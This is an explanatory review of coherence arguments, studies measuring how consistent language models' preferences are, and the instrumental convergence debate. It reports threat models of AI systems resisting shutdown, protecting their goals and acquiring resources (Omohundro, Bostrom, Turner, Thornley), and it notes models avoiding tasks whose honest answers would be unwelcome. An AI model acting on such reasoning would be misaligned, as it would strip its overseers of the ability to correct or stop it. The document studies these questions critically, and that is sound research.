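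AI Impacts argues that pressure towards coherence also pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour, because a system with conflicting preferences and its developers both have a reason to remove the conflict. This may well be true of systems that already care about outcomes to some extent. It is less persuasive in general, because making preferences consistent doesn't determine what they are about. For example, a system that likes taking round trips might become more consistent about taking them.

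### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own objection targets the axiom of completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. A person with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album has no preference between them, and may still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. A person who is merely indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either one once someone adds a dollar to it. An agent with a preferential gap cannot be represented as maximising expected utility over those options.

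Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has a gap between B and each of the others. Suppose it starts with A. It may trade A for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and then trade B for A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the same egg and a dollar less.

However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Having turned down A to get B, the agent refuses A− and keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A− to B.

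An agent that plans ahead can follow the rule without having to act against a preference. Suppose it has turned down A and must later choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than A and Z is worse than Y. The rule forbids Y, which seems to force the agent to take Z, the worse option. But Z is then also worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades it will be offered, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Under those assumptions, the rule protects the agent from every money pump that targets completeness. This also weakens the case for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson takes completeness for granted when he constructs money pumps against agents that violate them.

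The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past. After turning down A, it will not exchange the album for the plain egg, though it might have if it had never been offered A. No single ranking of A, A− and B fits both choices. A defender of utility theory could fit them by ranking whole histories, but Shah's construction does that for every agent, so describing an agent as maximising utility over histories does not distinguish it from any other. If utility may depend only on outcomes, some agents avoid sure losses without maximising it.

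The main practical difficulty with the rule is that it requires foresight. Suppose A+ is better than A, the agent has a gap between B and both of them, and the only way from A to A+ is through B. An agent that considers only the current offer may keep A and miss A+. A comment under *Why Not Subagents?* accepts that the agent must recognise the whole sequence of trades, and raises the worry that real agents will sometimes be too short-sighted to do so. That might give them a reason to fill their gaps, but an agent with complete preferences can be short-sighted too. If it ranks B slightly below A and sees only the first offer, it will also keep A.

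A more serious reply concerns the gains an agent misses rather than the losses it suffers. *Why Subagents?*, the predecessor to *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that a market of utility-maximising traders can't be exploited, yet doesn't itself maximise utility, because what it prefers depends on how it reached its present state. Any unexploitable system with gaps in its preferences could be viewed as such a market, or as a committee. Nate Soares countered that the members would make contracts with one another until the whole committee acted as a single maximiser.

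A committee whose members can each veto any change may still have reason to become a utility maximiser. Suppose it has two members, and two changes are equally likely to come up. One would raise the first member's utility by 3 and lower the second's by 1, and the other would do the reverse. If each member vetoes the change that harms them, neither change happens and both gain 0. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever change comes up, each can expect to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Under this agreement, the committee accepts any change that raises the sum of its members' utilities, so it maximises a single utility function.

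The committee's members have an incentive to fill the gaps in its preferences because their vetoes made them miss expected benefits, even though nobody was money-pumping them. This is a better argument than the original money pump, but it needs more premises. The members must foresee roughly what will come up, and they must be able to bind themselves, since whoever loses from the actual change will want the veto back. An AI system whose gaps are an accident of training may contain nothing like two members who could bargain. Its developers could still fill the gaps by rewarding average performance, if the tasks happened to involve options on both sides of a gap.

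### Safe from exploitation without the full theory

Coherence arguments have further weaknesses even if we set gaps aside. Riley Harris summarises a paper in which the philosopher Adam Bales rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict how expected-utility maximisers will behave. (The last claim belongs to a later dispute about what utility theory predicts.)

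Bales shows that an agent can violate continuity without suffering a sure loss, so avoiding exploitation doesn't require maximising expected utility. An agent might prefer a wonderful holiday to an ordinary one but refuse any additional risk of death, however small, to get it. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of death, and also a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. It gets something it wants for every penny, even though its choices look odd. Bales gives the example of an AI designed to promote wellbeing that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of such suffering, and we can't call this a malfunction without objecting to its values.

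Mathematicians can model such an agent with an ordered list of utilities. The agent compares options by the risk of death first, and considers everything else only to break ties. Since almost every action alters the risk of death by some tiny amount, ties would be rare, and the agent would spend nearly all its effort on staying alive. An ordinary maximiser that gave death an enormous negative utility would often do the same. So the theorem doesn't apply without continuity, but our predictions may change very little. Bales takes seriously the option of keeping the axiom as a simplifying assumption. Gaps in preferences matter more, because an agent with them can leave things as they are in many cases where a maximiser would act.

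The usual argument that AI will avoid being exploited is based on selection. Developers try to make systems capable and keep only the best ones, and a system is less capable to the extent that others can exploit it. This pressure is real, but it removes a weakness only if the weakness shows up and is worth the effort of fixing. KataGo was intensely selected for winning at Go and still had an exploitable flaw. Companies and governments control most of the world's resources even though their choices are often inconsistent, so an agent can evidently be quite incoherent and still have a lot of power.

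### When thinking has a price

The arguments so far assume that agents have unlimited time to think. MacIver (2014) observes that people generally presume the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to "logically omniscient" beings, which have worked out every consequence of what they believe. No physical system is logically omniscient. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if the trillionth digit of pi is 7. A logically omniscient agent would value it at either £10 or nothing, but an agent that can't compute the digit in the time available may reasonably value it at £1. Anyone who knows that the digit isn't 7 can then sell that agent the ticket at a guaranteed profit. A bounded agent can avoid all such losses only by refusing to bet on anything it hasn't worked out, and it would then miss many good bets.

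The theory of bounded rationality, a term coined by the economist Herbert Simon, is the study of how to choose well with limited information, time and computing power. Limits on computation change which procedure is best, as well as adding errors. If an agent has 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible plans, and checking them all at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. A good agent has to do something else, such as follow habits, reuse old plans, or stop at the first plan that is good enough. If full planning would earn 10 points but use up 4 points' worth of time, while a habit earns 7 and uses up half a point, the agent does better by following the habit (6.5 against 6). It may then never represent the outcomes that a planner would compare.

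Defenders of the ideal can apply maximisation to the choice of program instead of to the program's own decisions. If the set of programs that could run on a given machine is finite, at least one has the highest expected utility after accounting for the resources its computation uses. In that sense the best bounded agent is still the solution to a maximisation problem. But the designer or the training process would have to solve that problem, which is usually much harder than the task the agent faces. The best program also need not maximise anything itself. It could be a collection of habits that each work well where they apply, with conflicts too rare or too minor to be worth removing.

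More computing power will make some of these shortcuts unnecessary. A superintelligence could check every plan in cases where a person has to guess. But it would also take on harder problems, some involving other agents about as capable as itself, which it couldn't simulate completely. Its choices might be close to the ideal in small, well-defined tasks and still differ from it in kind over a long project.

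An agent can be universal in what it is able to learn without being built to maximise anything. Pedro Ortega's *Universal AI as Imitation* (2026) describes an agent, based on Solomonoff's method of prediction, that learns from demonstrations, language and feedback. It can learn to behave like any computable function, with only finitely many large deviations. A teacher could train it to maximise reward, whereas AIXI does so by definition. Such an agent isn't necessarily safe or predictable, because its behaviour depends on what it is taught. Like AIXI, it is a mathematical ideal that ignores limits on computation.

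### What is proved and what is predicted

The mathematical results in this dispute are compatible with one another. Preferences that satisfy the four axioms can be represented by a utility function. Any behaviour can be represented by a utility function over complete histories. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid sure losses by following Thornley's rule, if its strict preferences are transitive and it has enough foresight. These results apply to any person or superintelligence that meets their conditions, and no experiment on current AI models could overturn them.

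The claim that a particular superintelligence will maximise expected utility in an informative sense depends on several further empirical premises. The system must have preferences, and these must be mainly about outcomes rather than its own conduct. Its training or its own reasoning must remove the inconsistencies and gaps in those preferences. It must also have enough computing power, relative to its problems, to choose nearly as an ideal expected utility maximiser would.

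Each premise can be true to a degree, and more so in some tasks than in others. Training on long tasks makes the premise about outcomes more plausible than it was when Shah wrote, and fierce competition would make it more plausible that inconsistencies are removed. No comparable argument shows that gaps will disappear. Researchers can check some of this by measuring how consistently AI models choose and whether they become more consistent as they become more capable.

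## Do AI models behave more like ideal agents as they become more capable?

If capable minds tend towards maximising expected utility, as coherence arguments imply, then more capable AI models should make more consistent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported this trend in *Utility Engineering*. Later experiments support part of their finding but raise doubts about whether giving consistent answers amounts to having goals.

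### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because models sometimes favour one letter. From the answers, they estimated the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other. Since 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones.

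They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak Φ(1) = 84% of the time. When the fitted utilities correctly predict choices left out of the fitting, a single ranking plus some noise accounts for the model's answers.

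The fit improved steadily as models got larger, and the preference cycles that money pumps exploit became rarer. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of them.

Transitivity is only one of the four axioms, so Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries. They compared the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, even when a model had to work out the probabilities, as with a future election. This is stronger evidence for the ideal-agent model than the lack of cycles, because an AI can rank outcomes consistently without valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

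When rewards were delayed, by contrast, more capable models looked more like people and less like an ideal agent. Offered $1,000 now or a larger sum later, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, and more capable models fitted this pattern more closely. A simple hyperbolic discounter divides each sum by one plus the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month (1,000 against 750), but it prefers $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 (107 against 77). If it applies the same rule a year later, it will reverse its plan. An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage each month never does this.

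Forced choices also can't reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, because the model has to pick something. Mazeika and colleagues take growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness. On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B" regardless of the order of the options, which they interpret as a way to express indifference. Averaging over both orders improved the fit, but a model with a gap might behave the same way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then consistently chooses it.

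A more basic difficulty is that consistent answers don't have to express desires. If researchers asked a capable model which of two cities has more people, its answers would contain very few cycles and a Thurstonian model would fit them well, but that wouldn't show that the capable model wanted cities to be large. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to another kind of question, but the models still only had to state a choice, not act on it.

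### Changing the form of the question

*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which became one of the paper's most widely discussed results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o showed this preference because it was forced to choose. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

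Khan and colleagues found similar instability in surveys of five leading models. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often moved a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. In another experiment, the models rated cover letters written in different cultural styles. Asking them to explain their reasoning before rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

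Mazeika and colleagues had run their own robustness checks. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed them within long software logs, and the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated. The two sets of results are compatible because all of these checks still forced the model to choose. A forced choice can reveal a slight leaning and whether it is stable, but not whether it matters when the model is free to set it aside. When GPT-4o had a neutral option, it did set the leaning aside. This may be because it has no real preference, or because its developers trained it to say that all lives are equal.

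Studies from 2026 suggest that models' consistency depends heavily on what researchers vary. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic choices were highly transitive, but that economically irrelevant features still affected them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes work by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but substantially fewer when models reasoned more before answering. That reduction fits the idea that inconsistency comes partly from too little computation.

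Numerical judgements seem to be less consistent than choices. If a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $220 for another, $80 should be the fair price for switching from the second to the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for such judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. However, the models were estimating what a person would want, so the result concerns their skill as advisers more than any preferences of their own.

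*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that inconsistency is just noise around one ranking. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70%, a single ranking with equal noise on every option implies that it will choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In moral dilemmas, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b broke this rule more often than chance would explain. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* can accommodate some violations because it lets the amount of noise vary between outcomes. But several rankings predicted the choices better than one, so gpt-oss-20b looks more like the committee of subagents discussed earlier than a single maximiser.

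### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

An expected-utility maximiser ranks outcomes and acts to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested eight models on trade-offs that involved shutdown, deletion, oversight and reduced computing power, and varied how much was at stake. Of 48 combinations of model and scenario type, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and only five met the study's standard for meaningful coherence. The 26 results without a trade-off are ambiguous, since an agent that cares nothing about shutdown would also make the same choice however much was at stake. Unstable switching between choices, which appeared in 22 combinations, is better evidence against a unified set of preferences.

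In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave the choices consequences by requiring 20 models to start on whichever task they picked. The models tended to prefer shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting lists alphabetically, and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Cycles may have declined partly because more capable models were less prone to picking options by their position, a pronounced habit in several models. When options are in random order, a model that always picks the first one would produce as many cycles as if it chose by coin toss.

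Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran the most direct test of whether a model's ranking of outcomes motivates it. The utilities they fitted for seven models correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Other models judged the entries without knowing which version had produced them.

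Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the incentive had no detectable effect. The models could have done better work, because entries written after a plain instruction to try hard beat those written with the standard prompt in 76.8% of comparisons. The models also responded to the prize to some extent, since entries written for a harmful cause were worse than those written for no cause.

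A defender of the ideal-agent model could say that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or that they had learned to give every client the same quality of work. The models' reaction to harmful causes makes disbelief less plausible as a full explanation. The second explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't support the ideal-agent model, because a model that works equally hard regardless of the result is following a rule about its own conduct, and the utilities fitted to its answers don't predict what it will do.

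### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

A widely cited study of AI "incoherence" measures something different from this. It began with a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, in which one small group ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". The survey measured impressions, and the people who ranked coherence disagreed widely.

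In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author, replaced impressions with a calculation. They gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has a lot of variance. "Error incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It doesn't measure whether the model has a single set of preferences, which is another sense of "coherence".

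The share can rise while a model improves in every respect, as these invented numbers show.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Strong | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 67% |

The strong model has less than half the variance of the weak one, and its total error is 85% lower. It scores as more incoherent only because its bias fell by a larger proportion than its variance.

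Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Model size had no such consistent effect. As Qwen3 models grew, that share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

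They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Combining several attempts can reduce variance. If the strong model in the table averaged four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 and its error incoherence from 67% to 33%. But an agent that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

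### What the hot mess result says about goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics reply that the paper's measure, error incoherence, reveals little about goal pursuit. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error incoherence of zero, but it isn't pursuing anything. A good poker player varies their play on purpose, and the measure could count that variation as incoherence. A superhuman system might fail once in a million attempts, and even if those failures were completely random, they would reveal nothing about what it was trying to do in the other 999,999.

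Most of the tests also have correct answers that the models were trying to give, and the models' errors came mainly from a lack of ability. The worry about superintelligence is that an able system will pursue a different goal. A system that hid its aims and answered every test question correctly would have no errors to analyse.

In a revised summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues clarify that their measure describes the composition of errors, not their frequency. Their best argument for the measure is that a capable system with a stable wrong goal should miss its intended target in the same direction each time, which would show up as bias. If errors on long tasks mostly scatter, that is some evidence against such a goal in the models tested. They also accept that capable models may consistently pursue the wrong thing if developers reward it, so their results make choosing the right reward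 relatively more important.

The finding about length holds up best against the criticism. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, and found that the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but their errors were considerably more scattered. This shows that the difficulty of the question isn't the whole explanation, even if hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more scattered mistakes. It doesn't prove that reasoning for longer causes the scatter, because a model may go on for longer when an attempt has already become confused.

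The result most relevant to the dispute about goals comes from the safety questions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time it was asked. A system that consistently aimed to stay on, and had no reason to hide that aim, would probably have answered more uniformly. But this is one model from 2025 answering a hypothetical question, so we can infer little from this about what a more capable agent would do if someone tried to switch it off.

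### Longer tasks

Some critics question whether AI is getting less coherent, since it can complete ever longer tasks. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Longer tasks require a model to be much more reliable at each step, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. If any mistake ruins the task, a model must get each step right 93.3% of the time to complete a 10-step task half the time, and 99.93% of the time for a 1,000-step task.

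This growth is compatible with the hot mess result. A model can fail much less often on long tasks even if its remaining failures are mostly scattered, just as the strong model in the table has a smaller error but a higher share of variance. The growth does count against a broader reading of the result, that capable systems would be too disorganised to pursue anything for long, because a model that finishes a 16-hour software project has directed its actions at one outcome through many intermediate steps.

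However, somebody else chose that result, and the model may stop pursuing it when the project ends. Success on long tasks therefore supports the premise that training organises behaviour around outcomes within a task, but it doesn't show that a model has one set of preferences across tasks. An ideal agent also might not do well on these tasks, since it could be perfectly consistent and know nothing about software.

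The most direct evidence on the ideal-agent model therefore concerns transitivity, lotteries and effort. More capable models answer questions about outcomes more as an ideal agent would, at least when the format stays the same. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that these answers don't yet determine how hard a model works or what it works for. Error incoherence and time horizons are less direct evidence because they measure how reliably a system does what someone asked, and a system could become extremely reliable without acquiring a utility function of its own.

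## Would minds with different goals seek the same means?

AI models may come to pursue goals more consistently than they do now, but consistency alone would not tell us what the goals are. If agents with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same means, as the thesis of instrumental convergence holds, we can predict part of what a superintelligence would do without knowing what it wants. (A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.)

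### Any goal with any intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

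Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this narrow definition matters. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except any that falls on a Tuesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

Bostrom gives a similar answer to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Häggström (2018) examines moral realism as one of four challenges to the theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. If anyone who fully understood the moral facts would want to act on them, a sufficiently intelligent machine might become good. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand those facts. This saves the thesis only as a claim about planning, not about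 reason in general.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. If it is true, we can't infer that a superintelligence must be kind because it is intelligent. But it is no reason to think that any actual developer would end up with a superintelligence whose goal is to count grains of sand.

### From a goal to the means

The chess robot that resists being turned off is one step in a longer argument. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, sets it out roughly as follows:

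1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Once it is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. An improvement pays off for the rest of its existence, so it will want to improve itself.
3. A careless change could alter its goals, so it will first work out exactly what they are.
4. It will remove inconsistencies from its choices, if that isn't too expensive, and so come to act like an expected-utility maximiser.
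5. It will protect its goals from change, because a future self with different goals wouldn't serve the present ones.
6. It will keep itself running and acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

Steps 2 to 5 don't apply to a system that cannot rewrite itself, but the argument for staying on depends only on the first and last steps. Omohundro also allows exceptions to step 5. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let others see it, because a credible threat deters attacks.

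Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to try to survive if its final goal extends some way into the future and the agent, if it still exists then, can make success more likely. The argument doesn't depend on self-improvement or on the agent valuing survival itself. Bostrom uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that agents would tend to preserve their final goals, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources.

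He qualifies each of these. If software can copy itself, the survival of any one copy may not matter, provided something continues to pursue the goal. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a suitable rock. Rivals may also have already taken all the resources within an agent's reach. But even a machine with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to keep checking its count, if doing so had no drawback and it had nothing better to do.

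Summaries of the two arguments often drop the words that limit them.

| Qualifier | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "sufficiently" advanced or intelligent | Systems that can't work out that going off would frustrate their goals |
| "a wide range of final goals" | Goals that the means would not help, such as a wish to be off by midnight |
| "a wide range of situations" | Cases where the means is unavailable, unnecessary or too costly |

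Bostrom introduces the instrumental convergence thesis as a claim about "almost any intelligent agent", but his formal statement covers only "many intelligent agents". A wide range of goals can still leave out most goals, so anyone who wants to say "most" needs a way to count them.

### Counting the outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and aims to collect reward. The power an agent has in a state is measured by averaging the reward an optimal agent could obtain from there over many possible assignments of rewards.

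For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path ends in a single room, where the agent must stay. The right path leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent can settle in whichever it likes. If we draw the four rooms' rewards independently from one continuous distribution, ties have zero probability and each room is equally likely to be the best, so the best room is on the right with probability 3/4. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the agent can expect a reward of 1/2 on the left and 3/4 from the best room on the right, so going right also gives it more power.

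The result doesn't depend on random draws. If we assign any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, to the rooms, the largest is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove similar theorems for much larger environments, provided that the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind the other, as the three rooms on the right include a copy of the one on the left. Whatever rewards we start with, most ways of shuffling them among the states favour the action that keeps more options open.

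Shutdown resembles the room on the left, because an agent that is off stays in one state. If it could otherwise settle in any of 1,000 states, the best state is one of those, not shutdown, in 1,000 cases out of 1,001. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where the player can do more by staying alive. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's score. This tendency comes from the structure of the environment, not from any human-like instinct.

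The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The environment is finite, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent acts optimally, which even superhuman systems rarely do.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent is extremely patient and maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.
- Every way of shuffling the rewards counts equally.

How often an agent goes right depends heavily on its patience. Suppose the hall also has a reward, drawn in the same way as the others. An agent that cares only about its next step compares the hall with the room on the left, and goes right half the time.

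The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the agent can leave any one of three messages before it shuts down, and cares which one people read. Shutting down and staying on then have three possible outcomes each, and either is equally likely to include the best one. The shutdown result therefore applies to an agent for which being off is a single outcome, not to one that cares what happens afterwards.

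Even an agent that could gain power may have no use for it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the action that gives more power is optimal with probability 1/3, and the alternative with probability 2/3, because the more powerful position is a detour for most goals. A traveller may likewise skip a large railway station with trains to three towns if a nearer station serves the right one. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power, but they expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal agents and conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

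### What is worth having and what is worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help them achieve their goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

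Some defenders reply that resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because costs depend on ability too. An agent that can acquire something in a second gives up less of almost anything else it might want than an agent that needs a year.

Gallow then grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He draws a random value for each way the world could turn out, independently of the others and from a distribution symmetric around the same average. If the agent faces a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one keeps the agent alive and the other destroys it.

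When there are three or more actions, those with more predictable results are more likely to be the best choice. Suppose one action has a certain outcome, while each of two others gives equal chances of four outcomes, and we draw the value of every outcome from the same bell curve. The certain action will be best about 40% of the time, and each gamble about 30%. Averaging over four outcomes pulls a gamble's expected value towards the middle, so it is less often the best or worst of the three. Gallow points out that this bias doesn't clearly favour survival, since a novel and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by surviving.

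Gallow finds two other biases, one towards preserving present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and one towards actions that allow more choices later. The second explains the 3/4 in the small case. The agent at the fork has four complete plans, one for each room, and three of them begin by going right. But if it couldn't control which of the three rooms it ended up in, going right would be a single gamble, and on Gallow's assumptions would be the better choice only half the time. So when an action allows more choices later but makes the outcome less predictable, the biases conflict. In a reply to comments on a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which would win in a particular decision. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe weakly at best.

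Gallow's critics can reasonably object to his random sampling of goals. Under his assumptions, how much an agent values a world with 1,000 paperclips is no evidence of how much it values one with 1,001. Hardly any goal that a person has, or would give to a machine, is like that. If we sampled only from goals of the form "as much of X as possible", resources would help with nearly all of them. But this objection assumes something about what a machine's goals are, and instrumental convergence was appealing because it seemed to require almost no such assumptions.

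Other philosophers challenge different premises. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, so they dispute one of the few biases Gallow accepts. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. Sharadin doubts that either this account or its main rival can support the dangerous version of the thesis.

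### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many final goals. Self-preservation might help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. So an agent that values chess won't necessarily try to survive, even though surviving would help it play. Whether it tries also depends on its other goals and how much weight it gives them.

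Thorstad adds that the argument for existential risk requires an agent to resist shutdown in situations where carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals. A machine whose goal is to win chess tournaments against people, for instance, needs people to keep holding them. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of situations, but not necessarily these.

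However, an agent can care about people and still resist being shut down. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six conditions, an agent that expects a better result if it keeps running will reliably try to stop them from pressing it. A medical system that believed it was about to cure a disease might meet these conditions, even if its cure was dangerous.

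Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI system might likewise prefer to carry on with its work unless somebody asks it to stop. One way to get such a system is to reject Thornley's condition that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the shutdown button, and not about whether it has interfered. This shows that resistance to shutdown isn't inevitable, but not that developers can reliably train the preference. Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the problem greatly reduce a model's performance.

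### Goals that come from training

Developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random. Bostrom notes that, besides convergence, we could predict what a superintelligence would want from the goals its designers succeed in giving it or from any human mind it was copied from. Convergence is most useful when we know almost nothing about an agent's final goals, but we know something about how developers train their systems. Gallow acknowledges that training a system for a task probably makes it more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary, but sets the point aside.

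In the small case, the figure of 3/4 assumes that each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best one. If the left room is best under 90% of the goals that training tends to produce, an optimal agent goes left 90% of the time. If training rewards only things in the rooms on the right, the agent always goes right. We can't determine which of these is closer to the truth by counting possible goals.

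Some kinds of training would weaken the conclusion that minds with different goals would seek the same means. Developers can reward a system for stopping when asked, and they can give it short tasks. A system whose only goal is to finish a report by noon has no reason to keep itself running until one o'clock. It may still resist being interrupted at eleven, but it has little reason to copy itself to other machines or accumulate money.

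Some kinds of training would strengthen the tendency to seek the same means. If developers set long tasks and reward only the result, training favours systems that get round obstacles, and an operator who wants to stop the work is an obstacle. Goals such as increasing a company's profit have no natural end point, and more resources nearly always help achieve them. Training systems to imitate people may also lead them to seek these means, as Russell argues, but that isn't evidence that different goals lead to the same means.

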